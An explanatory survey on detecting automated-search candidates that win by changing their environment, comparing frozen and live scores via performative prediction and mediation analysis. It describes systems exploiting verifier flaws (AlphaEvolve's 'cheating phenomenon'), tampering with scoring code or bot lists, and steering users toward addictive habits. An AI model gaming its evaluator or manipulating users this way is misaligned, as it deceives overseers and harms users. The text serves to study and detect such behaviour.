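# Comparing frozen and live scores to detect candidates that win by changing their environment

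## How a search can win by changing what scores it

An automated search improves a design by trial and error. A generator proposes many candidates, such as programs, policies or trained models. An evaluator scores each candidate's behaviour, and the search builds the next round from the best scorers. The method relies on the score measuring the candidate. But if the evaluator includes people, markets or other machines that respond to the candidate, the candidate can raise its score by changing them. One proposed way to catch this is to score every candidate twice, once where nothing can react to it and once where everything can, and compare the two scores.

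### Proposing, scoring, selecting

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a large language model rewrites programs, shows the loop in its simplest form. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. A typical problem of this sort is to find a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-sided cycles. The language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs so far. A fixed piece of code, which the user normally supplies, runs each new program and returns a score, in this case the number of edges minus a penalty for forbidden cycles. The higher-scoring programs become the parents of the next generation. The evaluator consists only of that fixed code, so a given graph gets the same score every time.

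The same loop now runs on software that serves people. *Try Before You Evolve* (2026) describes searches in which a language model rewrites the training code of a recommender, the program that chooses which items to show a user. The search keeps a rewrite only if the retrained model gives a higher rank to the items that users went on to choose. It compares rewrites on one group of users, uses a separate group to decide which to promote, and never uses any user's latest choice. These users are recorded data, so nothing the recommender does can affect them.

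The evaluator is far larger when the score is a real-world metric. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes a search that Google runs on YouTube's ranking models. One language-model agent proposes changes, trains the changed models and scores them on records of past user behaviour. A second agent ranks the results once a day, sends the top few to live experiments on real traffic, and writes the outcomes into a journal that both agents read. The final metrics are proxies for long-term user satisfaction and take days or weeks to arrive. The evaluator in such a search is everything between the candidate's behaviour and the number in the journal, including the code that computes the metric, the records that code reads, the rule that assigns users to an experiment, and the users themselves, with their moods and habits.

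In one run, the YouTube system used only live results to tune four settings of the reward, the rule that defines what the ranking model is trained to maximize. Within two weeks it found a combination that raised the metric for that part of the site by 0.21%. Several months of manual attempts had found no combination that improved both this metric and the site-wide one. The gain may come entirely from better ranking, but a live score alone cannot distinguish a better ranking from one that changed what its users do.

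### Why selection is enough

A search can favour a candidate that changes its users even if no candidate has that as an objective. Suppose a candidate's score is q + e, where q is what it earns by doing the task in the original environment and e is what it earns because its actions changed the environment. The generator varies both parts, since almost everything a recommender does has some side effect, but the evaluator returns only their sum. The search keeps the candidates with high sums, so the survivors have a higher e, on average, than the population they came from. Their descendants inherit these side effects with new variations, and the next round selects among them in the same way.

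Suppose q and e vary independently and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. When a candidate scores above the average, the expected share of its lead that comes from side effects is Var(e) / (Var(q) + Var(e)). If side effects make up a fifth of the variance, a candidate ten points above the average gained, on average, two of those points by changing its environment. The share grows as the search runs out of real improvements, because the candidates then differ less in q but may still differ in e.

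This works only if the change lasts long enough to benefit the candidate that caused it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied the mechanism with myopic learners, which train only on the present step's reward, not on later consequences. It placed them inside population-based training, an outer loop that periodically replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth. The outer loop compares learners' scores after their earlier actions have taken effect, so later consequences affect which learners are copied. A larger population makes it more likely that some learner will profit from those consequences by accident and be copied. In the paper's toy tests, learners almost never exploited the shift without the outer loop but often did with it.

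The formal account does not require intention either. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) say that an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. A program can meet both conditions without having a model of its users.

Selection also favours lucky candidates, for the same reason. *EvoRank* (2026), a study of language-model search over ranking programs for online shops, found that some evolved training objectives looked better on the data used to select them but lost the advantage on fresh data. The real differences were smaller than the noise in the search's own scoring. When the same search method was applied to a space with larger real effects, its gains held up in all three runs. A winner's lead may therefore come from skill, side effects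 and chance in unknown proportions.

### Three routes to a high score

Suppose a school judges a teacher by her class's average mark in a yearly exam. She can raise the average by teaching better, which is doing the task better. She can also persuade the weakest pupils to stay at home on the day, so that the exam measures a different class. This is environment shaping, which means raising one's score by changing the state of the environment in which one is scored. Or she can notice that the correct option is nearly always the longest and train her pupils to tick the longest one. She is then exploiting a static scorer flaw, an error in the scoring rule that raises her score without her changing the environment.

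Evaluator tampering is environment shaping that targets the scoring mechanism itself, such as its code, files or raters. A teacher does this if she corrects the answer sheets after the pupils have left.

The same thing can happen in software. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict, as Krueger and colleagues point out. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank then charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely and the forecast more accurate.

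Static flaws are common wherever code does the scoring. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. Some of their problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, but the verifier checked it only at separate points. A program could therefore pass with a function that dips below zero between those points. The flaw existed before the program ran, and running the program did not change it. Repairing such scorers takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

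A candidate can tamper with its score only if it has a path to the scoring mechanism. Everitt and colleagues mention versions of *Super Mario* in which a particular sequence of moves lets the player execute arbitrary code, which a capable agent could use to set the score directly. Wang and colleagues had to close a more ordinary path, because part of their search rewrites the reward. A model that has to predict only clicks reaches a lower loss (a smaller training error) than one that has to predict clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. A search that compared rewards by loss would therefore promote whichever candidate gave its model the easiest task. Wang and colleagues instead score these candidates on a separate measure, such as how well the model's predictions match the occasions when people watch for a long time.

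Shaping the environment is not always clearly distinct from tampering with the evaluator. On social media, for example, users are both the audience and the raters. Everitt and colleagues cite the hypothesis that the platforms' algorithms influence users' emotional state to collect more "likes", and would count this as reward tampering if it is true.

### Scoring twice

The proposed test separates environment shaping from the other routes by comparing each candidate's scores with and without a reaction from the environment. A candidate's frozen score is its score on a snapshot, which is a stored state of the environment that no candidate can change, or on a log or replay that does not react to it. Its live score is its score in a reactive environment, where users, vehicles or other agents respond to what it does. The gap is the candidate's live score minus its frozen score, where higher scores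 are better.

A log records what happened while an earlier policy, the baseline, was running. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) uses a log from Yahoo's front page that holds, for every visit, information about the user, the article displayed, and whether the user clicked. A replay goes through such a log and presents each visit to the candidate as if it were happening now. In the paper's version, the replay counts the recorded click or non-click if the candidate picks the article the user saw, and skips the visit otherwise. Every click in the log predates the candidate, so the candidate cannot have caused any of them.

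Driving research distinguishes more finely between frozen and reactive tests. *NuPlan* (2021), a benchmark for software that plans a car's path, has three tasks. In the open-loop task, the benchmark scores the path the planner proposes at each moment, but the car follows the recorded route. In the non-reactive closed-loop task, the car follows the planner's path while all other traffic repeats its recorded movements. In the reactive closed-loop task, the other traffic also responds to the car.

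Even in the nuPlan benchmark's reactive simulations, not everything reacts to the planner. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed model of driver behaviour, but pedestrians and other vulnerable road users replay their logged movements because their behaviour is hard to model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces these cars with agents that learned to behave like human drivers. A simulator can reveal that a planner wins by changing how other road users behave only if their reactions are modelled. For example, if simulated pedestrians cannot react, a planner that would win by frightening them off a crossing shows no resulting gap between its frozen and live scores.

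In the ideal case, where the two settings differ in nothing but the ability to react, each route leaves its own trace:

| Route | What the candidate changes | Frozen score | Live score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task better | Only its own output | Rises | Rises |
| Environment shaping, including evaluator tampering | Users, markets, other agents, files or raters | Stays put | Rises |
| Exploiting a static scorer flaw | Only its own output | Rises | Rises |

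The comparison can thus expose shaping, but not static flaws, which raise the frozen and live scores equally. It can expose shaping because, as Everitt and colleagues note, reward tampering can occur when the actions that optimise the reward take place in the environment where the reward is computed. In a frozen run, those actions cannot affect how the reward is computed.

### Where the terms come from

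Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that changed the outcome it predicted. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer by showing that if the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published.

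Machine learning researchers long assumed that models cannot influence the source of their data. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption and defined performative risk as a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide this risk into two parts, one for learning under present conditions and one for steering the data somewhere more favourable. Around the same time as Perdomo's paper, Krueger and colleagues coined "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The term "reward tampering" comes from AI safety research. Everitt and colleagues limited it to inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and explicitly excluded merely gaming a reward function.

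Engineers had separately been comparing frozen and live scores, because live tests are slow and can annoy customers. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes how companies use offline tests to draw up a shortlist and then run an A/B test, in which some users get the current system and others get the challenger. Li and colleagues found that their replay agreed well with live tests at Yahoo. But *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014) reports that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline and the worst live. *Recommender Systems* calls the weak or missing correlation between offline and live tests an open challenge.

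In this older practice, a disagreement is treated as a fault in the offline test, while in the proposed test it is treated as possible evidence about the candidate. The swissinfo.ch result shows the risk of drawing that second conclusion too quickly. A recommender that does worse live is unlikely to have won by changing its readers' behavior. The disagreement more likely arises because popular stories fill the log whether or not anyone recommends them.

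The log can also be biased. *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (2015) describes how an algorithm in production influences what users do, so its offline score tends to rise over time as those effects accumulate in the data. Freezing the score prevents a candidate from changing the data used to score it, but that data still includes any influence the baseline already had.

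### Shaping that people want

Krueger and colleagues stress that a system's influence on its own data can be desirable. Their example is a device that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the drivers brake in time, the device has changed its data by making its own prediction false. This change serves the device's purpose, which is to prevent crashes. A news recommender that manipulates its readers does not serve its purpose, because it was meant to predict the interests they already had.

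The collision warning also shows how much the gap depends on the metric. Scoring the device on the accuracy of its predictions counts every crash it prevents as a false alarm, so its live score falls below its frozen one. If the metric is instead the number of crashes, the frozen score shows no benefit, because the drivers in the log never heard the warning. The device's benefit then appears only in the gap, and a rule that rejected every candidate with a large positive gap would reject the device.

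Ordinary driving depends on such influence too. A car that merges into a busy lane relies on the driver behind to make room. In a replay, the recorded car behind keeps to its old course and may run into the merging car. *NuPlan*, citing earlier work, attributes the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to other traffic that fails to react in this way. A planner that merges competently can therefore score much better live than frozen for the harmless reason that the driver behind brakes to let it in.

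## What the difference between frozen and live scores measures

A merging car and a manipulative recommender can both score higher live than frozen. Interpreting this gap requires a precise definition of it. The clearest one comes from performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict.

### Learning and steering

Perdomo and colleagues represent the environment's reaction by a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ. For a recommender, D(θ) describes how users behave once θ has been choosing what they see. If the environment doesn't react, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

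The map covers only the changes that deployment causes, so it leaves out the effects of holidays and news. Under the map, deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever ran before. In practice, users remember, so the distribution also depends on how long the candidate ran and what preceded it.

Let Risk(θ, D) be the expected loss of model θ on data drawn from D. The performative risk is then PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)). Here θ appears twice, once as the model being scored and once as the cause of the data. To separate these roles, let φ be the baseline, whose deployment produced the present data. Adding and subtracting Risk(θ, D(φ)) gives the identity by which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide this risk into learning and steering:

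PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term, Risk(θ, D(φ)), is the candidate's loss on the data the baseline produced. The bracket is the change in the candidate's loss when the data shift from D(φ) to D(θ). A candidate learns by reducing the first term and steers by making the bracket negative. A frozen test estimates only the first term, which Perdomo and colleagues call the decoupled performative risk and write as DPR(φ, θ), with the environment first.

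Their example is a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a signal X, which is either +1 or −1. It predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The true probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so θ measures how bold the forecasts are and ε how strongly the coin responds to them. Suppose μ = 0.15 and ε = 0.25, and the baseline always forecasts 50%. The formulas then give these results:

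| θ | Forecast of heads when X = +1 | True chance of heads, live | Frozen loss | Live loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 50% | 65% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.15 | 65% | 68.75% | 0.2275 | 0.2163 |
| 0.20 | 70% | 70% | 0.2300 | 0.2100 |
| 0.30 | 80% | 72.5% | 0.2500 | 0.2050 |

On the frozen coin, the best forecast is the true probability, 65%. On the live coin, the 80% forecast has the lowest loss even though it overstates the coin's bias, because extreme forecasts make the coin more biased and so easier to predict. The 80% forecaster is no better than the baseline on frozen data, so its whole live advantage of 0.045 comes from steering the coin.

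Repeated retraining ends at the 70% forecast if each new model learns from data produced under the previous one. No small change to θ then improves the fit to the present data, but a search on live scores would continue past 70%. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) splits the slope of the performative risk into a classical term, for changing the model on fixed data, and a performative term, for the data's response. At the 70% forecast the classical term is zero, but the performative term still lowers the risk as forecasts get bolder. Moving from 70% to 80% raises the loss on the existing data by 0.010, and steering then lowers the loss by 0.015.

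### From losses to scores

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) note in *Performative Power* that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, so the score can also be profit, watch time or distance driven. Let S(θ, D) be the score of θ in environment D. The live score is S(θ, D(θ)), the frozen score is S(θ, D(φ)), and the gap is the live score minus the frozen score. If the score is the loss with its sign reversed, the gap is the steering term with its sign reversed. A positive gap means that the candidate scores higher in the environment it produced, D(θ), than in the one it was given, D(φ).

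The baseline's gap is zero in the ideal case, because the snapshot already shows the environment that the baseline produces. A candidate's live lead over the baseline is therefore its frozen lead plus its gap. For two candidates scored on the same snapshot, one's live lead over the other is its frozen lead plus the difference between their gaps.

### Four scores instead of two

The difference between a candidate's frozen and live scores does not show whether other candidates would also benefit from the changed environment. Testing this requires scoring the baseline in that environment too.

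Take an invented video site that scores its recommender by the average number of minutes people watch per visit. The baseline earns 10.0. A candidate favours serials that end on cliffhangers, and after a month many users have acquired the habit of watching one more episode. The site now scores both recommenders in both environments:

| | Environment left by the baseline | Environment left by the candidate |
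|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Candidate | 10.2 | 12.0 |

The baseline's live score is 10.0 minutes and the candidate's is 12.0, so the candidate leads by 2.0 minutes. The candidate's frozen score is 10.2, which reduces its lead to 0.2, so the gap between the live and frozen leads is 1.8. The site gets the fourth score, 11.5, by taking a second snapshot at the end of the candidate's month and scoring the baseline on it.

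The fourth score splits the gap of 1.8 minutes into two parts. The baseline would gain 1.5 minutes from the new habit without any change to its recommendations, and so would any other policy that responds to the habit as the baseline does. The remaining 0.3 minutes is specific to the candidate, whose lead over the baseline grows from 0.2 with the old users to 0.5 with the new ones.

This split helps identify what changed. If a candidate had changed the site's code to add 1.5 minutes to every visit, the whole gap would be shared, because the baseline would gain the same 1.5 minutes. If users had instead learned to read one recommender's layout, most of the gap would be specific to that recommender.

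The two parts can also cancel. Suppose users came to ignore anything unlike the candidate's serials, so that the baseline scored only 8.5 in the candidate's environment while the candidate still scored 10.2. The candidate's gap would be zero, because a shared loss of 1.5 would offset a specific gain of 1.5. Yet if the site restored the baseline before its users recovered, time per visit would fall by 1.7 minutes, from 10.2 to 8.5.

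### Direct and indirect effects

The same problem arises in medicine. Suppose a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches affects the disease too. Causal mediation analysis divides the drug's total effect into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, which here is aspirin. In the comparison of frozen and live scores, the choice of policy corresponds to the drug, the state of the environment is the mediator, and the score is the outcome.

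Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes two ways of holding the mediator still. The controlled direct effect fixes it at one level for every patient, for example one aspirin each. The natural direct effect keeps each patient at the level they would have had without the drug. The two differ in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not.

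Replaying one hand-picked traffic scene gives a controlled direct effect. Using a snapshot of every user as the baseline left them is meant to give the natural direct effect, which is 10.2 − 10.0 = 0.2 in the video example. Many snapshots fall between these two, because they draw states at random from those the baseline produced without keeping each user's own. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) calls a close relative of this the "standardized" direct effect, in which the experimenter sets the mediator at random.

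Pearl also gives the example of a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor. The firm needs to know what the decision would be worth if the competitor did not react. This is a natural direct effect, which a frozen score measures for a candidate. The firm might also consider a bluff, in which the competitor reacts to a decision the firm has not taken. The value of the bluff is the indirect effect. On the video site, the bluff corresponds to running the baseline on users whom the candidate has changed, and the effect is 11.5 − 10.0 = 1.5.

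Pearl's indirect effect is therefore 1.5, while the gap is 1.8. The 0.3 difference requires both the new users and the candidate. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect into Direct, Indirect, and Interactive Effects* (VanderWeele, 2013) calls this 0.3 a mediated interactive effect and separates it from the "pure" indirect effect of 1.5. The gap counts the 0.3 as part of the indirect effect, which splits the total into 0.2 direct and 1.8 indirect. Adding it to the direct effect instead gives 0.5 direct and 1.5 indirect.

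This choice matters most when the interaction is large. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a drug that first activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the active proteins work alone, so both the direct and the pure indirect effect are zero although patients recover. Similarly, the 80% coin forecaster gains nothing on the frozen coin. The baseline gains nothing from the more lopsided coin either, because a constant 50% forecast always has a loss of 0.25. The gap includes the whole effect of the steering, which someone would miss if they checked only whether the baseline did better in the new environment.

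### What the measurements must assume

The live lead is a total effect, so randomly assigning policies is enough to measure it, as long as people in one group do not influence those in the other. Measuring the frozen lead requires more than random assignment. As *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) explains, the controlled direct effect involves only interventions, so an experimenter who can set both the policy and the environment can measure it. The natural direct effect is counterfactual because it depends on how a user would respond to the candidate while still in the state that the baseline would have produced.

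With people, this would mean testing the same person under both conditions, which Pearl notes is rarely feasible. It is often easy in a simulator, where the operator can save the state that the baseline left and start both policies from that copy, without letting the state react.

When nobody can restore the state, Pearl's result for experiments requires a set of background traits that neither the policy nor the environment affects. Among people who share these traits, the score a person would produce under a given policy and state must be independent of the state in which the baseline would have left that person. An experimenter who can randomize both policy and state can then measure the lead in each state and average the leads, weighting each by how common its state is under the baseline. Estimating the pure indirect effect of 1.5 requires the same condition, but with the state the candidate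 would produce instead of the baseline's. The gap of 1.8 is the total effect minus the natural direct effect, so estimating it requires the conditions for estimating both.

Data from people whom nobody randomized require stronger assumptions. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four. Translated to this setting, the recorded traits must account for

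- common causes of the policy and the score;
- common causes of the environment and the score;
- common causes of the policy and the environment;
- any remaining dependence between the score a user would give under one policy and the state that user would be in under another.

Randomizing the policy satisfies the first and third assumptions, but not the second. People with plenty of free time may acquire the cliffhanger habit more readily and also watch more anyway. Random assignment gives both recommenders equal numbers of such people, but within each group they would still be overrepresented among those with the habit. An analyst who compared users with and without the habit would then attribute some minutes to the habit that are due to free time. The fourth assumption is harder still, because nobody observes the same user under both policies at once.

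### What the identity leaves open

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call their identity a "tautology". It adds a quantity and subtracts it again, so it holds for any candidate, any baseline and any loss. We can use it to tell whether a gain comes from the candidate's performance on existing data or from the change to the data, but not whether that change was legitimate.

For example, Hardt and colleagues mention that a video platform could reward creators for making consistent videos, which would make the videos' popularity easier to predict. It could also recommend addictive videos to viewers. Both are steering and could produce the same gap, but only the second exploits people's weaknesses. Hardt and colleagues treat harm and power as distinct concepts and say that getting from one to the other takes "additional substantive arguments".

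Freezing only part of the environment can locate the source of a gain more precisely. If users can react but the code that counts their minutes is frozen, any remaining gap cannot come from tampering with that code. Pearl defines such path-specific effects generally, and some training methods discussed later build on them. But they are harder to estimate from data, and Pearl gives an example that cannot be identified even in a model without hidden common causes.

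The size of the gap also depends on the choice of φ. The 80% coin forecaster has a gap of 0.045 when measured against the baseline that always says 50%, 0.015 against the 70% forecaster, and zero against a snapshot taken under its own influence. The forecaster and the coin's response to it are the same in all three cases. Likewise, if the video site took its snapshot after the candidate's month, the candidate would have a frozen score of 12.0 and no gap, even though it would have changed the site's users just as much.

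This matters when a search makes each winner the next baseline and takes a new snapshot every time. Each winner might change users only slightly more than the previous one did, so the gap between frozen and live scores would stay small even as the changes added up over many generations. Comparing the latest winner with the original snapshot would show the accumulated change, which is one reason to discuss the choice of snapshot separately.

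The frozen lead also depends on φ. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that a controlled direct effect varies with the level of the mediator when the exposure and the mediator interact. On the video site, the candidate leads by 0.2 minutes among the old users and by 0.5 minutes among the new ones, so neither figure is its lead in general.

### How much steering is available

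A candidate can gain from steering only as far as it can move its environment. Hardt and colleagues measure this capacity by performative power, the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data by any action open to it. Let z(u) be the present data of person u, and z_f(u) that person's data if the firm took action f. Then

P = the maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

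where dist is a chosen measure of distance. For a video site, z(u) might be the time a person spends on some type of video and dist the difference in minutes.

This limits the gap between the frozen and live scores. Suppose the score changes by at most L when the data move by one unit. If the snapshot shows the present environment, the candidate's data lie at an average distance of at most P from it, so the gap is at most L × P in either direction. If the snapshot comes from another policy in the firm's repertoire, its data and the candidate's data each lie within P of the present, so they are at most 2P apart and the limit becomes 2 × L × P.

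By the same reasoning, Hardt and colleagues show that the model with the lowest loss on a frozen snapshot of past data has a live loss at most 4 × L × P above the lowest possible. If P is zero, frozen and live selection are equivalent, and a candidate can win only by learning.

The limit can also be used to check a suspicious gap. If L is 1 and no action could shift people's data by more than half a minute on average, steering cannot explain a gap of 1.8 minutes measured against the present environment. The gap must have another cause, perhaps chance or an unrepresentative snapshot.

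Performative power depends on the market as well as on the software. In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, people change their own features to obtain a favourable decision, as long as its benefit to them outweighs the burden of the change. A monopolist has the most power over them, and tailoring decisions to individuals increases it. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, competition reduces each firm's power to zero at equilibrium. By this reasoning, a search can steer people more when it optimizes a service they cannot easily leave.

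Real platforms have measurable power. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second position to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the average click rate in the second position. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged people's search results. Consistently moving the top result down changed its traffic by as much as 66%. Both figures measure the immediate effect of a display on clicks. To produce the lasting shift in the video example, a recommender would have to change people's tastes or habits, which these figures do not show.

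Such experiments also give only a lower bound on P, because each one measures the effect of a single action and P is the maximum over all actions. Ruling out steering requires an upper bound, which individual trials cannot supply without further assumptions, however many are run. This is especially difficult in an automated search, because the generator keeps adding possible actions, and the strongest one may belong to a candidate it has not yet proposed.

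## Choosing what to freeze

The size and meaning of the gap between the frozen and live scores depend on what the frozen run holds fixed. An operator can freeze only the code that computes the score, or also the data that the code reads, then the behaviour of other people and machines, and finally every recorded outcome. Anything left unfrozen can react in both runs, so its effect enters both scores and drops out of the gap.

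### Four levels of freezing

The candidate on the invented video site earned 12.0 minutes per visit live and 10.2 frozen. Suppose the code that counts the minutes skips accounts on a list of suspected bots. A candidate could raise its average by altering the code to count paused videos, getting people who watch very little onto the list, or giving users the habit of watching one more episode.

If the operator keeps a clean copy of the code and runs it over the candidate's own month of visits, only the altered code produces a gap. Adding a copy of the bot list from before the month also reveals the second trick. Neither copy reveals the habit, because both counts use the same visits by the same changed users. These two levels take little work, since a single live run supplies both scores without simulating users.

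To detect a candidate that wins by changing its environment, the operator must estimate what people would have watched if they had not reacted to the candidate. This requires either recorded behaviour or a restored state. The test that freezes the most fixes all outcomes, so the candidate's actions have no effect, even on the candidate itself.

| What the frozen run holds fixed | Shaping that appears in the gap | Shaping hidden in both scores |
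|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | Changes to the code | Changes to its data; influence on users, drivers or traders |
| Code and the data it reads | Changes to either | Influence on users, drivers or traders |
| Code, data and other actors' behaviour | All of the above | Effects through anything the replay still lets the candidate move |
| All recorded outcomes | Everything the candidate causes | None that began after the snapshot |

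Shaping that happened before the snapshot stays hidden at every level.

Freezing more also brings more harmless differences into the gap. New bots that appear during the month are missing from a month-old bot list, so they are counted as people. A replayed driver cannot make room for a merging car. So it helps to score a candidate at several levels of freezing. If the score is still 12.0 minutes with the clean code and the old bot list, but 10.2 with the old users, the extra 1.8 minutes came through the users. When two causes interact, each one's share depends on which the operator freezes first, as with the 0.3 of those minutes that needed both the new users and the candidate.

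### Replaying a market

Trading firms usually test a strategy on recorded market data before they risk money on it. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compares this kind of replay with a market of simulated traders who respond to what happens.

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. The best ask is the lowest price any seller offers, the best bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the mid price is halfway between them. A market order immediately accepts the best available offers. A large one uses up those offers, which moves the mid price.

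The researchers replayed one hour of real trading with 86,615 recorded events. One program resubmitted the recorded orders at their original times, another matched buyers with sellers, and an experimental trader added a single market order. The trader bought in 100 runs and sold in another 100, each time ordering twice the quantity on offer at the best price. The researchers then tried orders of 50%, 200%, 300% and 1000% of that quantity, with 40 runs for each size. They compared the mid price in every run with the mid price in the same replay without the extra order.

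The price jumped and then drifted back. After sales it returned to its original path and stayed there, while after purchases it moved towards that path without settling on it. Larger orders moved the price further and delayed its return. Orders of 50% had a slight effect in the opposite direction, which also faded.

A completely frozen market would have shown no jump. This replay still reacts a little, because the experimental order consumes recorded offers and leaves a thinner order book for later orders. The price then reverts because the recorded traders submit the same orders they submitted on the day, regardless of the price change.

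In the interactive version, the same experimental trader faced 100 "zero intelligence" agents, simple programs that choose at random whether to buy or sell and set their prices from a private estimate of the share's value. The trader bought or sold everything on offer within 1% of the best price. The researchers ran 100 pairs of simulations, each with one run that included the order and one that did not. After the order, the price settled at a new level and did not return to the old one.

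Balch and colleagues attribute this mainly to two reactions. The order changed how many shares the agents held, and therefore what they would pay for more. Some agents accept the current quote to get an immediate trade, so a change in the quote changed their behaviour. The emptied order book can explain only a brief effect, because these agents cancel their old orders whenever they return to the market.

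The two versions set the order size by different rules, so the sizes of their price moves are not comparable, and neither version scored a trading strategy. But the price paths suggest what a gap between frozen and live scores would reveal. Suppose a search scores trading programs by the value of their shares at the end of the day. A program could buy heavily to push up the value of the shares it already holds. In the replay, the price drifts back before the close and most of the gain disappears, but among reacting traders the gain lasts and shows up in the gap. If the search instead valued the shares one second after the purchase, the replay score would include the jump too, and the gap would miss much of the program's effect on the price.

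A frozen score can also be too high, because a strategy tuned on a replay may exploit a price history that would have changed if the market had responded.

Balch and colleagues do not conclude that either version is better. The lasting price change fits existing models of large trades more closely, but their artificial market may be unrealistic in other ways. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) point out in *ABIDES* that nobody can both place an order and not place it at the same moment, so a real market cannot settle the matter. Their simulator, on which both versions ran, makes the comparison possible by repeating the same day with one change. It gives every trader a separate stream of random numbers, so an extra random choice by the candidate does not change the numbers other traders receive.

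### Replaying traffic

The nuPlan driving benchmark covers the more frozen end of the scale. Its planners steer the test car in the non-reactive and reactive modes but not in the open-loop one, and other cars respond only in the reactive mode. *Towards learning-based planning* gives these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Planner | Open-loop | Non-reactive | Reactive | Reactive minus non-reactive |
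|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (straight ahead at constant speed) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 | +0.05 |
| IDM (follows the lane and the car ahead) | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |
| Raster (neural network) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| UrbanDriver (neural network) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.01 |

UrbanDriver's score drops by 0.22 between the first two modes, although no other road user reacts in either. Part of the reason is that the open-loop score measures how closely the plan matches the human driver's path, while the other two measure things like collisions, progress and comfort. Also, once UrbanDriver steers the car, its small errors lead to situations that were absent from its training data. Subtracting the open-loop score from the reactive one would mix these effects with the planner's influence on other drivers. Only the last two modes share a metric and differ solely in whether the traffic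 reacts, and the score differences between them are small.

Replayed traffic can make the non-reactive score meaningless, because a recorded car will drive into the planner's car if the planner brakes where the human driver did not.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) took scenes from nuPlan and gave the test car a feasible path that differed from the recorded one in direction, lane position or speed. In 83.46% of 2,636 scenes, at least one replayed car then collided with it. The rate would be much lower in ordinary driving, because the researchers picked scenes and paths that created a conflict. But they also checked that sensible drivers could have avoided the collision, so the replay failed on paths that a competent planner might choose.

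nuPlan's scoring rules reduce the problem by not penalizing a planner for being hit from behind. This keeps an artefact of the replay from lowering the score of a planner that brakes, but it also gives the planner little incentive to account for the traffic behind it. That static flaw affects both frozen and live scores.

Short replays give the traffic less time to become unrealistic. In *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for planners that work from camera and laser data, the planner sees one moment and commits to a four-second plan, and nothing reacts to it. Across 151 planners in 396 scenes, this kind of score agreed better with nuPlan's closed-loop score than nuPlan's open-loop score did.

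That closed-loop score normally used replayed traffic too, so the main finding covers planners that can correct their course but not drivers who can react. When the researchers substituted reactive cars, the correlation hardly changed. They suggest the two tasks may be about equally difficult. This is reassuring for ranking ordinary planners, but a single planner that won by manipulating traffic would barely change a correlation across 151 planners.

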